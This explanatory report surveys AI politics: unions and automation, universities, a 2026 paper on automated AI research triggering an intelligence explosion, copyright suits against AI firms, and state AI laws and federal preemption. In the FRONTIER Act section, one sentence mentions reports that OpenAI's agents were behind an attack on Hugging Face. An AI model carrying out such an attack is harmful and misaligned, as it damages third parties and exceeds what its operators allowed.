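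Until the contract expires, no port it covers can open a fully automated terminal. On the west coast, where a different union accepted automation in return for other benefits, Los Angeles and Long Beach have some of the most automated terminals in the country. Land prices and cargo volumes also differ between the coasts, so the contracts only partly explain the difference in automation. Much of this equipment isn't AI in the modern sense, but the same contract clause could apply to equipment that is. In December 2024, Donald Trump sided with the dockworkers in trying to slow port automation, saying that the savings were nowhere near the harm to workers.

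### Drivers, nurses and the law

A union contract protects only the employees it covers, and a driverless lorry may belong to a company with no union. The Teamsters, who represent many American lorry and delivery drivers, have therefore turned to state legislatures. California's legislature passed bills in 2023 and 2024 to require a trained person on board heavy driverless vehicles, but Governor Newsom vetoed both. In Texas, which has no such rule, the company Aurora began commercial runs without a driver in 2025. Within weeks it put someone back in the driver's seat because the lorry's manufacturer had asked it to.

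Nurses' unions mostly object to software that overrides a nurse's judgement or helps a hospital employ fewer nurses, such as the unreliable sepsis tool that Epic sold to hospitals. Members of National Nurses United protested about this in San Francisco in 2024. In California, nurses already have a strong defence in a state law that doesn't mention AI. It requires at least one nurse for every five patients on an ordinary ward, so a hospital can't go below that ratio however good its software is, though it can still buy AI that helps the nurses it has.

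The AFL-CIO, the largest federation of American unions, wants workers to have a say in how employers introduce AI. It supports state laws on AI at work and opposes federal attempts to override them without putting strong protections in their place. It does not oppose AI itself, and in 2023 it formed a partnership with Microsoft to discuss workers' concerns and give workers a voice in AI development.

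Its Californian affiliate backed a bill to stop employers from relying only on software when they discipline or fire someone. Governor Newsom vetoed it in October 2025, but a 2026 California law deals with firing decisions made by AI alone. Such a rule still lets software recommend whom to fire, as long as a person decides. If the software recommends firing 200 people and a manager spends two minutes on each, the review would take less than seven hours and barely slow the employer down. The rule would slow the employer much more if the manager had to examine the evidence and hear each worker's side.

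### Slowing use and slowing development

Unions mostly slow the use of AI at work. The contracts and laws they win can reduce AI companies' revenue, leaving less money for the next model, but the effect is small as long as most customers are still free to buy. Engineers who build frontier models can slow development itself, because a company can't easily train a better model without them.

Unions have so far had more success than engineers. The dockworkers' contract rules out some kinds of automation at dozens of ports, and the writers' agreement removed one of the main financial reasons to replace a writer with a chatbot. No engineers are known to have stopped a frontier training run by refusing to work on it.

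The evidence that engineers influence company policy is stronger. Employees told Curi that they had helped move OpenAI from resisting regulation towards working with state lawmakers. The company backed a transparency bill in Illinois and, at the last minute, an auditing bill in California. Its president also dropped a planned political donation after staff complained. OpenAI says its positions depend mainly on what it sees in its own technology. Public opinion was turning against AI at the same time, so the company may already have been changing its position when staff pressed it to.

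Google's staff had a clearer success when they protested against Project Maven, a US military AI programme, and the company withdrew in 2019. But the programme continued without Google, and Computer Weekly reports that the US military has used it to choose targets in the Iran war. Refusing to train frontier models could fail in the same way unless engineers at several companies refused together.

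Their power may also be temporary. The DeepMind organisers told Steinhorn that they wanted a union before companies could claim that AI had made researchers replaceable. If recursive self-improvement goes far enough, a research strike will disrupt a company less, at the point when the engineers who signed the July letter expect to need a way to slow down.

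## What part do universities and media companies play?

AI companies hire many of their researchers from universities, so universities help speed up AI development even when their professors argue for slowing it down. Universities also rely on these companies for computing power and some of their funding. Media companies own much of the text that developers train on, and they influence what the public thinks of AI.

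### What universities provide and what they need

Researchers move to companies partly because companies have more computing power than even the top research universities, according to *Research Integrity and Academic Authority in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026). The US government allocated $1.5 billion to non-defence academic AI research, and Google spent that much on DeepMind alone. By 2024, companies were producing 90% of notable AI models. *Towards Industrial Convergence* (2025) reports that several studies have found AI research narrowing as industry's share of it grew, although some university teams replicate industry's advances with limited resources.

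Companies fund a small share of academic AI research. *Big Tech-Funded AI Papers Have Higher Citation Impact* (2025) used Scopus, a database of academic papers, to count industry-funded papers at top AI conferences. Their share rose from 0.6% in 1998 to 9% in 2022, though it was somewhat higher in 2020. Public and non-profit institutions were still the main supporters of AI research. The count covers only recorded funding, so it can miss other help from companies, such as free computing time or access to a model. Industry-funded papers also receive more citations than other papers, perhaps because companies choose strong researchers to fund.

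None of these figures shows that company money changes a professor's opinion about slowing AI. Universities' lack of computing power has a clearer effect, because those that can't train a frontier model can't easily check a company's claims about one.

Universities rarely take sides as institutions, but individual professors do. Some wrote letters supporting California's SB 1047 and others wrote letters opposing it. Being at Princeton helps Kapoor and Narayanan get attention for their case against restrictions. A politician may dismiss an AI company's call for regulation as self-interested, but this is harder to do when a professor with no shares in the company calls for the same thing.

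### The September 2026 paper

On 28 September 2026, professors and company researchers jointly asked governments to prepare for AI progress that compresses years of advances into months or less, in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026). Thirteen of the 22 authors, including Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, list a university. Four list a technology company: Jakub Pachocki of OpenAI, Jack Clark of Anthropic, Eric Horvitz of Microsoft, and Anton Korinek, who lists both Anthropic and the University of Virginia. The company researchers signed in a personal capacity, according to the Greek outlet InfoCom (2026).

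The paper concentrates on software because a company can put a better AI system to work on research almost immediately, whereas new chips and factories take years. Once AI systems are as good as expert AI researchers, a company could run many copies at once. The paper estimates that OpenAI can generate about 10¹³ tokens (pieces of text) a day and that a day of one researcher's work takes about 500,000, which gives the equivalent of 20 million researchers. That figure could be about ten times too high or too low, and it assumes that the expert systems would cost no more to run than today's.

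These AI researchers would build better successors, which would then work faster. But new ideas also get harder to find. In the paper's model, software quality *A* grows at the rate

growth rate = *c* × *A*^(*λ* − *β*),

where *c* is a constant, *λ* measures how much extra research labour helps, and *β* measures how quickly ideas get harder to find. The ratio *λ*/*β* is called *r*. If *r* is above 1, progress speeds up, and if it is below 1, progress slows down. Each doubling of *A* takes 2^(*β* − *λ*) times as long as the one before.

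The paper averages estimates from three areas of AI research to get *λ* = 1.40 and *β* = 1.01, so *r* is about 1.4. It assumes that AI does all the research and that the first doubling takes 4.5 months. The first row of the table gives the paper's result, and the other rows apply the same formula to lower values of *r*, with *β* set to 1.

| Value of *r* | Length of each doubling compared with the last | Time for nine doublings |
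|---|---|---|
| 1.4 | 76% | 17 months |
| 1 | 100% | 3.4 years |
| 0.7 | 123% | About 9 years |

In the first case, progress after 17 months is more than ten times as fast as today. But the estimates of *r* are very uncertain. Their 90% ranges are 0.73 to 2.09, 0.38 to 2.71 and 1.07 to 3.21, so two of the three include values at which progress would slow down.

The model also leaves out shortages of computing power and data. The paper discusses these separately, along with tasks that are hard to automate and processes that take time. It finds the evidence on computing power mixed. If experiments need to grow in proportion to the largest training runs, the limited data suggest that software alone can't produce an explosion. Training time is another problem, because the ninth doubling in the first row would take only about two weeks, while a frontier training run can take three months or more.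 Companies might get round this by repeatedly improving a model they have already trained, but the paper says it is unclear how far that can go.

The paper asks governments to find out how much AI research is automated, develop ways to steer and constrain an explosion, and prepare for its effects. Governments could require companies to report on automation and admit outside auditors, and could limit how much capabilities increase in a given period. Much of this resembles what Amodei has asked for. The paper warns that a badly designed rule could let a government slow every company except a favoured one, and it lists delayed benefits as a drawback of slowing down.

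The paper also shows how much professors rely on AI companies for facts. Its figures on how much research AI already does come from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. The paper acknowledges that much of the data governments need exists only inside such companies, and it calls for mandatory reporting for that reason.

### What the press made of it, and who disagrees

The paper ends with a warning that the window for action may close once an intelligence explosion begins. The Axios headline, *"Window for action may close" if AI begins improving itself* (Olson, 2026), makes the warning apply much sooner, because AI already helps to improve AI. *The window for action may close* (Stan, 2026) uses the same phrase but mentions the intelligence explosion in its headline.

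Press accounts also differ on how certain the forecast is. In the paper, "some tentative extrapolations" suggest that AI could complete months-long research projects by mid-2028. These assume that the length of tasks AI can complete will keep doubling about every three months, as it has since 2024 by METR's measure. A South Korean article, 정 (2026), *AI가 AI 개발하는 시대*, presents this as the researchers' own view that AI will automate most such projects within two years, and puts the threat to humanity in its headline. InfoCom calls the explosion uncertain and lists several things that could prevent it. *What If Automating AI R&D Triggers an Intelligence Explosion?*, a summary from GovAI, where Chan works, also describes the evidence as preliminary.

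HotNews.ro's *„Nașii AI” sunt îngrijorați că tehnologia va cunoaște o „explozie” periculoasă*, which relays an article in The Guardian, notes that Yann LeCun, often called one of the "godfathers" of AI along with Hinton and Bengio, did not take part. We can't infer his view of the paper from his absence, though he has long doubted that language models will lead to human-level intelligence.

Toby Ord, a philosopher who studies existential risk, questions the mathematics of the most extreme forecasts, in which progress becomes infinitely fast at a definite date. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (Ord, 2026) argues that this kind of growth is harder to reach than recent economic models suggest, and that growth can be faster than exponential without becoming infinitely fast. Ord thinks researchers have neglected the time AI takes to produce an improved successor. If each round of improvement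 includes a three-month training run, better software alone won't make the rounds much shorter. Chan and colleagues cite his work and accept that real constraints rule out infinite progress.

*AI Governance Should Prioritize Control and Knowledge Boundaries Over Limiting Intelligence* (2026) goes further than the September paper. It argues that major innovations need experiments, which take time however intelligent the experimenter is. It concludes that governments should limit what AI systems may do, how much damage they can cause and which secrets they can learn, instead of limiting how intelligent they are. It mainly criticises older predictions, including Yudkowsky's that AI could reach superintelligence within "weeks or less". Its argument about experiments also applies less to AI research than to biology, because AI can run many software experiments quickly. A government that followed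 this advice would still need to know what was happening inside AI companies.

### How copyright can slow AI or raise its price

Copyright affects AI development because developers train models on large amounts of text, music and images that other people own. A lawsuit costs a developer money and may force it to disclose internal documents. If a court rules that the developer needed permission, the developer has to find the owners and negotiate, or train on less material. Settlements and licences put a price on the material. In theory a high enough price could delay a model, but it would delay small companies first.

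In the United States, most of these cases depend on fair use, a rule that lets people use copyrighted work without permission in some circumstances. Judges weigh the purpose of the use, the nature of the work, how much the user took and the effect on the market for the original. The parties mainly dispute whether training serves a new purpose, which lawyers call "transformative" use, and whether AI takes customers away from the people whose work it was trained on.

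### Anthropic's $1.5 billion settlement

The novelist Andrea Bartz and two other authors sued Anthropic in 2024 for using their books to train its model Claude. In June 2025, Judge William Alsup ruled that the training was fair use, but that Anthropic had violated the authors' rights by saving more than 7 million pirated books in a "central library". Anthropic settled before the trial on the piracy began. The Indian Express' *US judge approves Anthropic’s $1.5 billion settlement of copyright lawsuit* reports that the trial could have led to damages of hundreds of billions of dollars.

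Another judge gave final approval on 20 July 2026. According to AP (2026), the settlement covers more than 482,000 books at about $3,000 each, and authors or publishers had claimed 91% of them. The judge awarded the authors' lawyers about $101 million of the $187.5 million they had requested. She rejected complaints that the settlement was too small. Some authors and publishers opted out and are suing Anthropic separately.

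The settlement raised the price of pirating books much more than the price of training on them. Alsup also held that a company may buy printed books, scan them and train on the scans. If other courts agree, a developer can lawfully train on a book for the price of a copy, perhaps $20, and an author will struggle to charge much more for a training licence. Anthropic could also afford the $1.5 billion settlement, which is less than 2% of the $81 billion it raised in its stock-market listing four months later.

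A settlement does not bind other courts, and judges have disagreed about AI training. The Rio Times' *Where US Courts Stand on AI Training* (2026), produced by an automated newsroom, summarises the main rulings. Two days after Alsup's ruling, Judge Vince Chhabria ruled for Meta against 13 authors because they had not shown that its models harmed the market for their books. He added that training on copyrighted work without permission will often be illegal, and that companies will generally need to pay for it.

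In September 2026 an appeals court ruled against ROSS Intelligence, a start-up that had used 2,243 legal summaries from Thomson Reuters to train a search tool. The court counted harm to a developing market in AI training data, a kind of loss that Judge Chhabria had refused to consider. But it distinguished the ROSS tool from models that generate new text, so the ruling may not help authors suing chatbot makers.

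### The New York Times against OpenAI

The New York Times sued OpenAI and Microsoft in December 2023 for training models on its articles. Other news organisations have sued too, and a federal court in Manhattan is hearing the cases together. In September 2026, OpenAI asked Judge Sidney Stein to rule without a trial that pretraining on news articles is fair use. The publishers have asked for a ruling of their own, and Stein had not decided by early November.

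PayAuthors' *OpenAI opposes the news publishers' summary-judgment motion* (2026) describes a brief in which OpenAI says its expert found 24 verbatim outputs in 20 million chats. That is about one in 830,000, but the count leaves out summaries in different words, which can also replace a newspaper. According to CNA's *New York Times-led group asks court to sanction OpenAI*, the newspapers in July accused OpenAI of deleting billions of relevant conversations or making them unsearchable, and asked the court to punish it.

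Internal documents support the publishers' claim of market harm. Digiday's *Paywall violation ‘eviscerates’ fair use defense* quotes Nick Turley, who runs ChatGPT, as writing that OpenAI's products are "largely substitutive, period". Microsoft found that people clicked through to the Times and the Daily News 83% to 93% less often from its chatbot than from its ordinary search engine. Some lawyers Digiday consulted thought the documents were devastating, while others thought they weren't enough to decide the case.

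OpenAI also drew a mixture of allies in the case. Boston 25 News' *Trump administration backs OpenAI in New York Times' copyright case* reports that the administration told the court that the public benefits of training "far outweigh any competitive harm". *OpenAI quotes 20 briefs, US government included, against New York Times* (Rijo, 2026) lists the 20 supportive briefs from which OpenAI published extracts on 30 October. CCIA and Chamber of Progress, which also lobby against state AI laws, filed two of them. Library associations, the Electronic Frontier Foundation and Public Knowledge, which defends broad fair use for everyone, also filed supportive briefs. A group can therefore help OpenAI train faster without belonging to the accelerator coalition on other questions.

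Publishers also organised around the copyright case between the New York Times and OpenAI. The National Newspaper Association (2026) says it joined a brief from the News/Media Alliance, along with ProPublica and the National Press Photographers Association. Schliep (2026) reports in *More Amicus Briefs Flood NYT, OpenAI Copyright Case* that actors and writers' groups filed briefs too. The Hollywood writers' contract had left the writers' own claims over training unresolved.

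A loss would cost OpenAI far more than Anthropic paid. The publishers say the case concerns 10.8 million works. At $3,000 each, OpenAI would owe $32.4 billion, and even at $300 it would owe over $3 billion. These prices are illustrative, and a court might value an article at much less than a book. A win for OpenAI might not end the litigation. Weld (2026) reports in *2nd Circ. Reopens Publishers' Copyright Suit Against OpenAI* that on 4 December another appeals court revived two other media companies' claims that OpenAI had removed copyright information from their articles.

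### How a plaintiff becomes a partner

Most media companies that sue want to be paid, not to stop AI. A spokesman for the Times said that both AI and creators can thrive if AI companies "pay fairly", and the newspaper licensed its articles to Amazon in 2025. Universal Music Group sued Udio, a company whose software generates songs, in 2024. They settled in October 2025 and agreed to launch a licensed music service together. The deal paid Universal, and Udio also stopped letting users download the songs they made.

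After a deal like this, the media company earns more if its AI partner does well. It has less reason to support rules that would slow that partner, although it may still want rules that make other developers pay. It may even benefit if licences are too expensive for its partner's smaller rivals.

AI companies also take a legal risk when they sign a licence, because owners they have not paid, including plaintiffs still in court, can cite it as evidence of lost income. David Buttle, who founded a licensing coalition for publishers, told Digiday that OpenAI, Microsoft, Google and several others have signed such deals, and that this proves news has a market price.

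### The British campaign

In a consultation in late 2024, the British government said it preferred to change the law to let AI developers train on copyrighted work unless the owner opted out. Musicians, authors and publishers fought the plan, and its opponents included Elton John, Paul McCartney, Dua Lipa and trade bodies such as UK Music. More than 10,000 people and organisations responded to the consultation, and just 3% supported the government's preferred option, according to Computer Weekly's *UK government puts brakes on opt-out copyright exemption for AI*. People who answer consultations tend to have strong opinions, so the result is better evidence of how well the creative industries organised than of what the public thought.

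On 18 March 2026 the technology secretary, Liz Kendall, said the government no longer had a preferred option on AI and copyright. UK Music called this a "major victory for campaigners", according to Tech Digest's *UK government U-turns on controversial AI and copyright plans* (2026). The trade body techUK warned that other countries were moving ahead. City AM's *Government drops AI copyright opt-out plan after industry backlash* reports that a House of Lords committee had just rejected a broad exemption and called for licensing first.

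The campaigners stopped the change they feared but did not get the rules they wanted. Ministers are still considering narrower exemptions, such as one for research. Ed Newton-Rex runs Fairly Trained, which certifies AI companies that license their training data. He objected in PetaPixel's *UK Creatives Score Victory Against AI Companies in Training Dispute* (2026) that even the opt-out remained possible. In October Caroline Dinenage, who chairs the parliamentary committee on culture and media, asked the government which minister was now responsible. She pointed out in her letter, the House of Commons' *AI and copyright* (2026), that the government had still not said what regulation it planned.

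The campaign preserved the existing law, which publishers say requires developers to get permission before training on their work. But it probably did little to slow frontier AI, because the largest developers can train their models in the United States. British start-ups have less choice about where they train.

### Can the media change people's minds about AI?

Newspapers that sue AI companies also report on them, and often get their stories from the companies. In *An Industry-Led Debate*, Brennen, Howard and Nielsen (2018) studied 760 articles on AI from six British news outlets. Nearly 60% were about industry products, announcements or initiatives, and a third of the sources worked in industry, about twice as many as in universities. The study predates ChatGPT, and coverage now includes many more accidents and warnings. The study did not measure what readers believed afterwards.

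Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, showed headlines to 10,800 people in three experiments. Some read about AI as a catastrophic risk, while others read about its present harms or its benefits. Headlines about catastrophe made people more worried about catastrophe, but no less worried about present harms. This is evidence against some campaigners' fear that talk of extinction distracts the public from bias and job losses. But the experiments measured opinions soon after people read a headline, so they don't show how long the change lasted or whether it affected anyone's vote.

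Both sides also pay online creators. Build American AI has paid lifestyle influencers, and the Future of Life Institute funds creators who explain the risks of AI. A follower may trust a familiar influencer more than a political advertisement, especially if the payment is easy to miss. Campaigns rely on this, but no known public study has measured whether these AI campaigns changed anyone's opinion.

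We can't judge from view counts whether a campaign's videos change opinions, because people who already agree are more likely to watch. The campaign could test this by showing its videos in some randomly chosen towns and comparing opinions there with opinions elsewhere several weeks later. Without such a test, we don't know how much the media contributed to the hostility towards AI in the November exit poll, because many of those voters had also used AI at work or seen their electricity bills go up.

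## Who has won the fight over American state AI laws?

The first major contest over an American state AI law was about California's SB 1047, and professors wrote letters for and against it. The companies and investors who opposed the bill won in September 2024, when Governor Newsom vetoed it. California, New York and Illinois have since passed narrower laws. Congress has rejected or left unfinished every proposal to override state AI laws, so states can still regulate AI. But their new frontier AI laws mostly require developers to disclose and check their safety practices, and none limits how fast a developer may build more capable models.

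### California's first attempt

State senator Scott Wiener introduced SB 1047 in February 2024. It applied to models that cost more than $100 million to train. Developers would have had to write safety protocols, undergo annual audits and report incidents within 72 hours, according to *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier AI Act (SB 1047)* in AGORA, a database of AI policy. They would also have needed a way to turn off any model they directly controlled. The state attorney general could have held developers liable if such models harmed people or threatened public safety, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Gov. Gavin Newsom vetoes AI safety bill opposed by Silicon Valley* (2024).

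The AI companies disagreed about the bill. OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed it, as did the investors Andreessen Horowitz and Y Combinator. OpenAI argued that the federal government should make such rules. Anthropic asked for changes, and after Wiener made several of them, Amodei told the governor that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs. Elon Musk supported the bill even though it would have applied to his own company, xAI. More than 100 current and former employees of AI companies signed a letter supporting the bill, including some from companies that opposed it.

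Hinton, Bengio and the Berkeley computer scientist Stuart Russell were among the bill's academic supporters. Fei-Fei Li of Stanford argued that it would harm university research and open models. Developers of open models had a particular reason to worry about liability, since they can't turn off copies others have downloaded. The actors' union SAG-AFTRA backed the bill, as did more than 100 people from film and television, including Jane Fonda and Mark Hamill.

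Newsom began his explanation of the veto by citing the AI industry's importance to California, which is home to 32 of the world's 50 leading AI companies according to the California Governor's Office's *SB 1047 Veto Message* (2024). He also thought that a law covering only large, expensive models could give the public a "false sense of security". He complained that the bill ignored whether a model was used in a high-risk setting, according to the Washington Examiner's *Newsom vetos ‘well-intentioned’ AI safety bill* (2024). The state's chamber of commerce, CalChamber (2024), thanked him and said the bill would have stifled innovation.

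Both of Newsom's objections are about choosing models by what they cost to train. A model that is cheap to train can be dangerous, and as training methods improve, a fixed cost threshold will miss more of the capable models. But these are reasons for a better threshold or a wider law, and the veto left California with neither. His point about high-risk settings applies better to a hiring tool than to a model that could help someone build a weapon, because that person would not be using it in a hospital or a bank. Mowshowitz replied in *Newsom Vetoes SB 1047* that the bill mostly required a company to have a safety policy, publish it and follow it.

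California's legislature can override a veto with a two-thirds vote in each house. The encyclopedia article *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* gives the bill's final votes as 30 to 9 in the Senate and 48 to 16 in the Assembly. The Senate vote was large enough for an override in a chamber of 40 members, but the Assembly vote was six short of the 54 Wiener would have needed.

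### SB 53 and the RAISE Act

Newsom asked a group of experts that included Li to advise the state on AI risks. Their June 2025 report favoured transparency, incident reporting and protection for whistleblowers. Wiener based a new bill, SB 53, on these ideas. Anthropic endorsed it, and Newsom signed it on 29 September 2025, exactly a year after he vetoed SB 1047.

New York's legislature passed the RAISE Act in June 2025. The original text would have banned the release of any model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Kathy Hochul had this ban removed, and in December she signed a version much closer to California's law. It takes effect in January 2027.

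| | SB 1047 (vetoed) | SB 53 | RAISE Act, as signed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who has the heaviest duties | Developers of models that cost over $100 million to train | Frontier developers with revenue over $500 million a year | Frontier developers with revenue over $500 million a year |
| Written safety plan | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Outside audit | Every year | No | No |
| Deadline for reporting incidents | 72 hours | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in immediate danger | 72 hours |
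| Ability to shut a model down | Required | Not required | Not required |
| Largest fine | 10% of the cost of the computing power used in training, or 30% for a repeat | $1 million per violation | $1 million, or $3 million for a repeat |

Much of what Mowshowitz considered the core of SB 1047 became law in SB 53. SB 53 dropped the parts most likely to delay a release, such as the audit and the prospect of large fines. For the companies with the heaviest duties under SB 53, a $1 million fine is at most 0.2% of annual revenue. Illinois brought back the audit in its July 2026 law, SB 315.

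### The ten-year moratorium

While California and New York were writing these laws, Republicans in Congress tried to stop states from regulating AI at all. In May 2025 the House passed a large tax and spending bill that included a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws. The sponsors put the moratorium in a budget bill because the Senate can pass one by a simple majority instead of the usual 60 votes.

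Technology companies, investors and the White House adviser David Sacks wanted the moratorium. Its opponents included attorneys general from both parties, Republican governors, child-safety groups and Steve Bannon. Senator Marsha Blackburn, a Republican from Tennessee, wanted to protect her state's law against AI imitations of musicians' voices. She negotiated a five-year version with Senator Ted Cruz, the moratorium's main supporter in the Senate, but then withdrew her support for it. On 1 July the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the moratorium.

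The margin exaggerates the opposition, since Cruz voted to remove the moratorium once he saw that it would lose. Still, its supporters had found a way around the 60-vote rule but couldn't get even a simple majority in a Senate their own party controlled. The Institute for Law & AI, where Charlie Bullock works, writes that the moratorium would have replaced state AI laws with "essentially nothing".

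### Overriding the states without Congress

An attempt to attach preemption to the annual defence bill failed later that year. On 11 December 2025 President Trump signed Executive Order 14365. A president can't repeal a state law by executive order, so the order relied on lawsuits and limits on federal funding. It directed the attorney general to set up a task force solely to challenge state AI laws in court. It also barred states with "onerous" AI laws from receiving money from BEAD, a federal broadband programme, for anything other than building networks.

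The Federal Trade Commission followed in July 2026, when it voted 2 to 0 to seek comments on a policy statement. The statement argues that federal regulation overrides a state law such as Colorado's AI Act wherever the two conflict. The privacy group EPIC answered that neither the president nor the commission has the power to override state law.

Colorado is the best evidence that this pressure worked. The Justice Department and xAI sued over the state's 2024 AI law, and in May 2026 Governor Jared Polis signed a weaker replacement before any court had ruled, as Broadband Breakfast reports. EPIC said the new law dropped important safety and testing requirements. But Colorado's legislators had postponed the original law in 2025, before the executive order, so they might have weakened it anyway. The threat did not stop New York, where Hochul signed the RAISE Act just over a week after the order,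 or Illinois, which passed its audit law the next summer.

The White House still needed Congress for anything permanent. On 20 March 2026 it published a legislative framework that asked Congress for a "minimally burdensome national standard". The framework also called for protecting children, respecting intellectual property and preventing a surge in electricity costs, according to AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026). CCIA, a technology trade group, welcomed the framework's urgency about American leadership, while EPIC called the framework "light on protection and heavy on promotion of dangerous AI systems".

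Mondaq's *The TRUMP AMERICA AI Act* describes a bill that would override state laws on how frontier developers manage catastrophic risk, but would also place many new duties on the industry. Republicans who agreed that Congress should override state laws disagreed about what should replace them.

### A Republican bill the White House called "unfixable"

Doug Fiefia, a Republican state representative in Utah who used to work for Google, introduced HB 286 for the 2026 session. The bill would have required the largest frontier developers to publish a safety plan, and a child protection plan for any popular chatbot that minors were likely to access. Developers would have had to report safety incidents to the state within 15 days, and whistleblowers would have gained a right to sue.

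On 12 February the White House wrote to the Utah Senate majority leader that it was "categorically opposed" to HB 286 and considered it "an unfixable bill". According to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026), a Utah House committee unanimously supported the bill, but it died in the Senate. Fiefia says he withdrew it.

HB 286, the bill the letter opposed, was moderate by the standards of the time. Its safety plans and 15-day deadline closely resembled those in SB 53, and the administration says it shares the bill's aim of protecting children. The White House was therefore objecting to any state regulation of frontier developers, even when Republicans wrote the rules.

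In June Fiefia won the Republican primary for a state senate seat with 69.5% of the vote, beating the incumbent, Dan McCay. Other Republican legislators could see that opposing the White House on AI had not stopped him from winning. But the result doesn't show that Utah's Republicans voted for him because of AI, since he was also known for a law that lets people move their data between social networks.

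### A three-year freeze

On 4 June 2026, two members of the House of Representatives, Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released the next proposal, a 269-page draft called the Great American AI Act. Obernolte had supported the ten-year moratorium, and Trahan wanted more oversight of AI companies. The draft would have stopped states from "specifically regulating the development" of AI models for three years. In return, developers with revenue over $500 million would have had to publish safety frameworks and submit to audits, with fines of up to $1 million a day.

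Trahan argued that under the draft, the federal government would regulate how companies develop models, while states would continue to regulate how people use them, including uses that lead to discrimination or consumer harm (Axios' *Trahan faces progressive pushback over federal AI regulation plan* (2026)). But some state laws on development have nothing to do with catastrophe. Her office acknowledged in a document that the draft would override one of them, a California law requiring developers to summarise their training data, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). It also said in the document that federal rules would replace the frontier safety laws in California, New York and Illinois.

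The Institute for Law & AI called the draft a true bipartisan compromise, "which means that everyone hates it". The industry group NetChoice liked having a single rulebook but feared that the audits would expose trade secrets. The Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* (2026) quotes the presidents of a teachers' union and a flight attendants' union, who gave the draft a "hard no", and Chip Roy, a conservative Republican, who called preemption a "non-starter". Americans for Responsible Innovation, a campaign group that Brad Carson of Public First also leads, ran advertisements against the freeze in Trahan's home state.

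On 16 June, 203 state legislators from 42 states, including Fiefia, asked Congress to take the freeze out. They included 104 Democrats and 98 Republicans. Route Fifty's *Worries mount about another state AI law preemption* (2026) quotes their complaint that the draft would override state laws "without implementing a federal framework to replace current state protections". The complaint was unfair on catastrophic risk, where the draft did offer a replacement, but reasonable about the loss of the training-data law and about a freeze that would have covered rules no state had written yet.

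State legislators have an interest in keeping their powers. That helps explain why the two parties were almost equally represented among the signatories, and it makes the letter weaker evidence that the draft was bad policy. The letter was still politically hard to ignore, because members of Congress often depend on the same local party networks as state legislators.

### The FRONTIER Act

Obernolte and Trahan spent seven weeks rewriting the part of the draft about frontier developers. They introduced the result, the FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925), on 23 July with two other Republicans and two other Democrats. It would replace the general freeze on laws about AI development with a ban on states imposing "new substantive obligations" on developers in three areas: transparency about catastrophic risk, independent audits and incident reporting. It would leave laws on privacy, child safety and the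 use of AI in place.

Rep. Lori Trahan's office's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) defines catastrophic risk as a foreseeable risk that a model materially contributes to at least 50 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion of damage, in a single incident. The duties increase with the size of the developer:

- Any company that trains a model with more than 10²⁶ operations would publish a report on the model's capabilities and risks, and report serious incidents.
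- A company that also had revenue above $50 million and had spent at least $1 billion on AI development in three years would publish a safety framework and have an outside auditor check each year that it was following it.
- A company with revenue above $5 billion and $10 billion of such spending would also hire a licensed verifier, with access to its records at any time, to judge whether its safeguards were good enough.

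The FRONTIER Act counts spending as well as revenue, so a start-up with $60 million of sales and billions from investors would be in its middle group, even though it would escape the heaviest duties in SB 53.

The bill would also let the commerce secretary suspend the training, release or internal use of a model that posed an imminent catastrophic risk. A provisional order would last 45 days and a final one 90 days, and the secretary could renew a final order only after finding that the danger was still imminent. SB 53 and the RAISE Act give no official this power, so someone who wants slower AI might accept the loss of some state laws in exchange for it. Companies would also benefit, because federal officials could no longer restrict a model on these grounds in any other way, and a developer could challenge an order in court.

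Several groups changed their position. Public Knowledge, which had objected to the June draft, supported the bill after its sponsors narrowed the preemption. *What They're Saying*, a press release from Rep. Lori Trahan's office, quotes Bullock calling it "by far the best AI safety bill ever introduced". It also quotes Encode, which had co-sponsored SB 1047, and Alliance for a Better Future, an ally of Leading the Future. A press release leaves out critics, and even some of the people quoted in this one wanted changes. AVERI, an institute that promotes AI audits, did not want state laws to lapse before their federal replacements were ready. The bill gives officials 180 days to write some of those replacements, so a state's audit rule could stop applying months before a federal one began.

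CCIA was not among the supporters whom Trahan's office quoted. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes* (2026) shows in its title that the group's opposition had softened but not ended.

The sponsors introduced the bill two days after the first reports that OpenAI's agents were behind the Hugging Face attack, and Erin Houchin, one of the Republican sponsors, cited the attack as a reason for it. But in September the bill was still in the House Energy and Commerce Committee, according to LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026).

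### From a ceiling to a floor

On 19 November, 16 days after Democrats won the House and Senate, Trahan published a summary of a new version with floor preemption, which overrides only state laws that are weaker than the federal one. If federal law gave developers 72 hours to report an incident, for example, it would override a state law that allowed 15 days but not one that required a report within 24 hours. The July version would have blocked both state laws.

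The change fits Axios's June prediction that a Democratic House would make fewer concessions on preemption. Trahan no longer needed Republican votes to get a bill through the House. According to Lau and colleagues, she may advance the new version without Obernolte, who had not agreed to it by the end of November. The new version would also require developers to disclose how they use AI to build new models and to have outsiders audit this. Amodei's November plan takes a similar approach to state laws.

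A floor is hard to apply when a state law is stricter than the federal law in one respect and weaker in another. A state might require faster incident reports, for example, but no audits. If a court compares the laws rule by rule, the state's deadline stands and the federal audit requirement also applies. If it compares them as a whole, it might decide that the state law is weaker and strike it down. Trahan had not released the full text by the end of November, so it was still unclear which test she intended.

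### One rulebook or fifty?

At a conference in Washington on 1 December, CCIA's head, Matt Schruers, debated preemption with Fiefia and EPIC's Alan Butler. Schruers argued that companies need one standard they can follow everywhere. Some state laws on online safety make a service check its users' ages, while other state laws restrict the personal information it would need to do so. States may also define an AI product differently. A large company can hire lawyers to deal with these differences, but a small one may have to withdraw from some states (Keith 2026, *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*).

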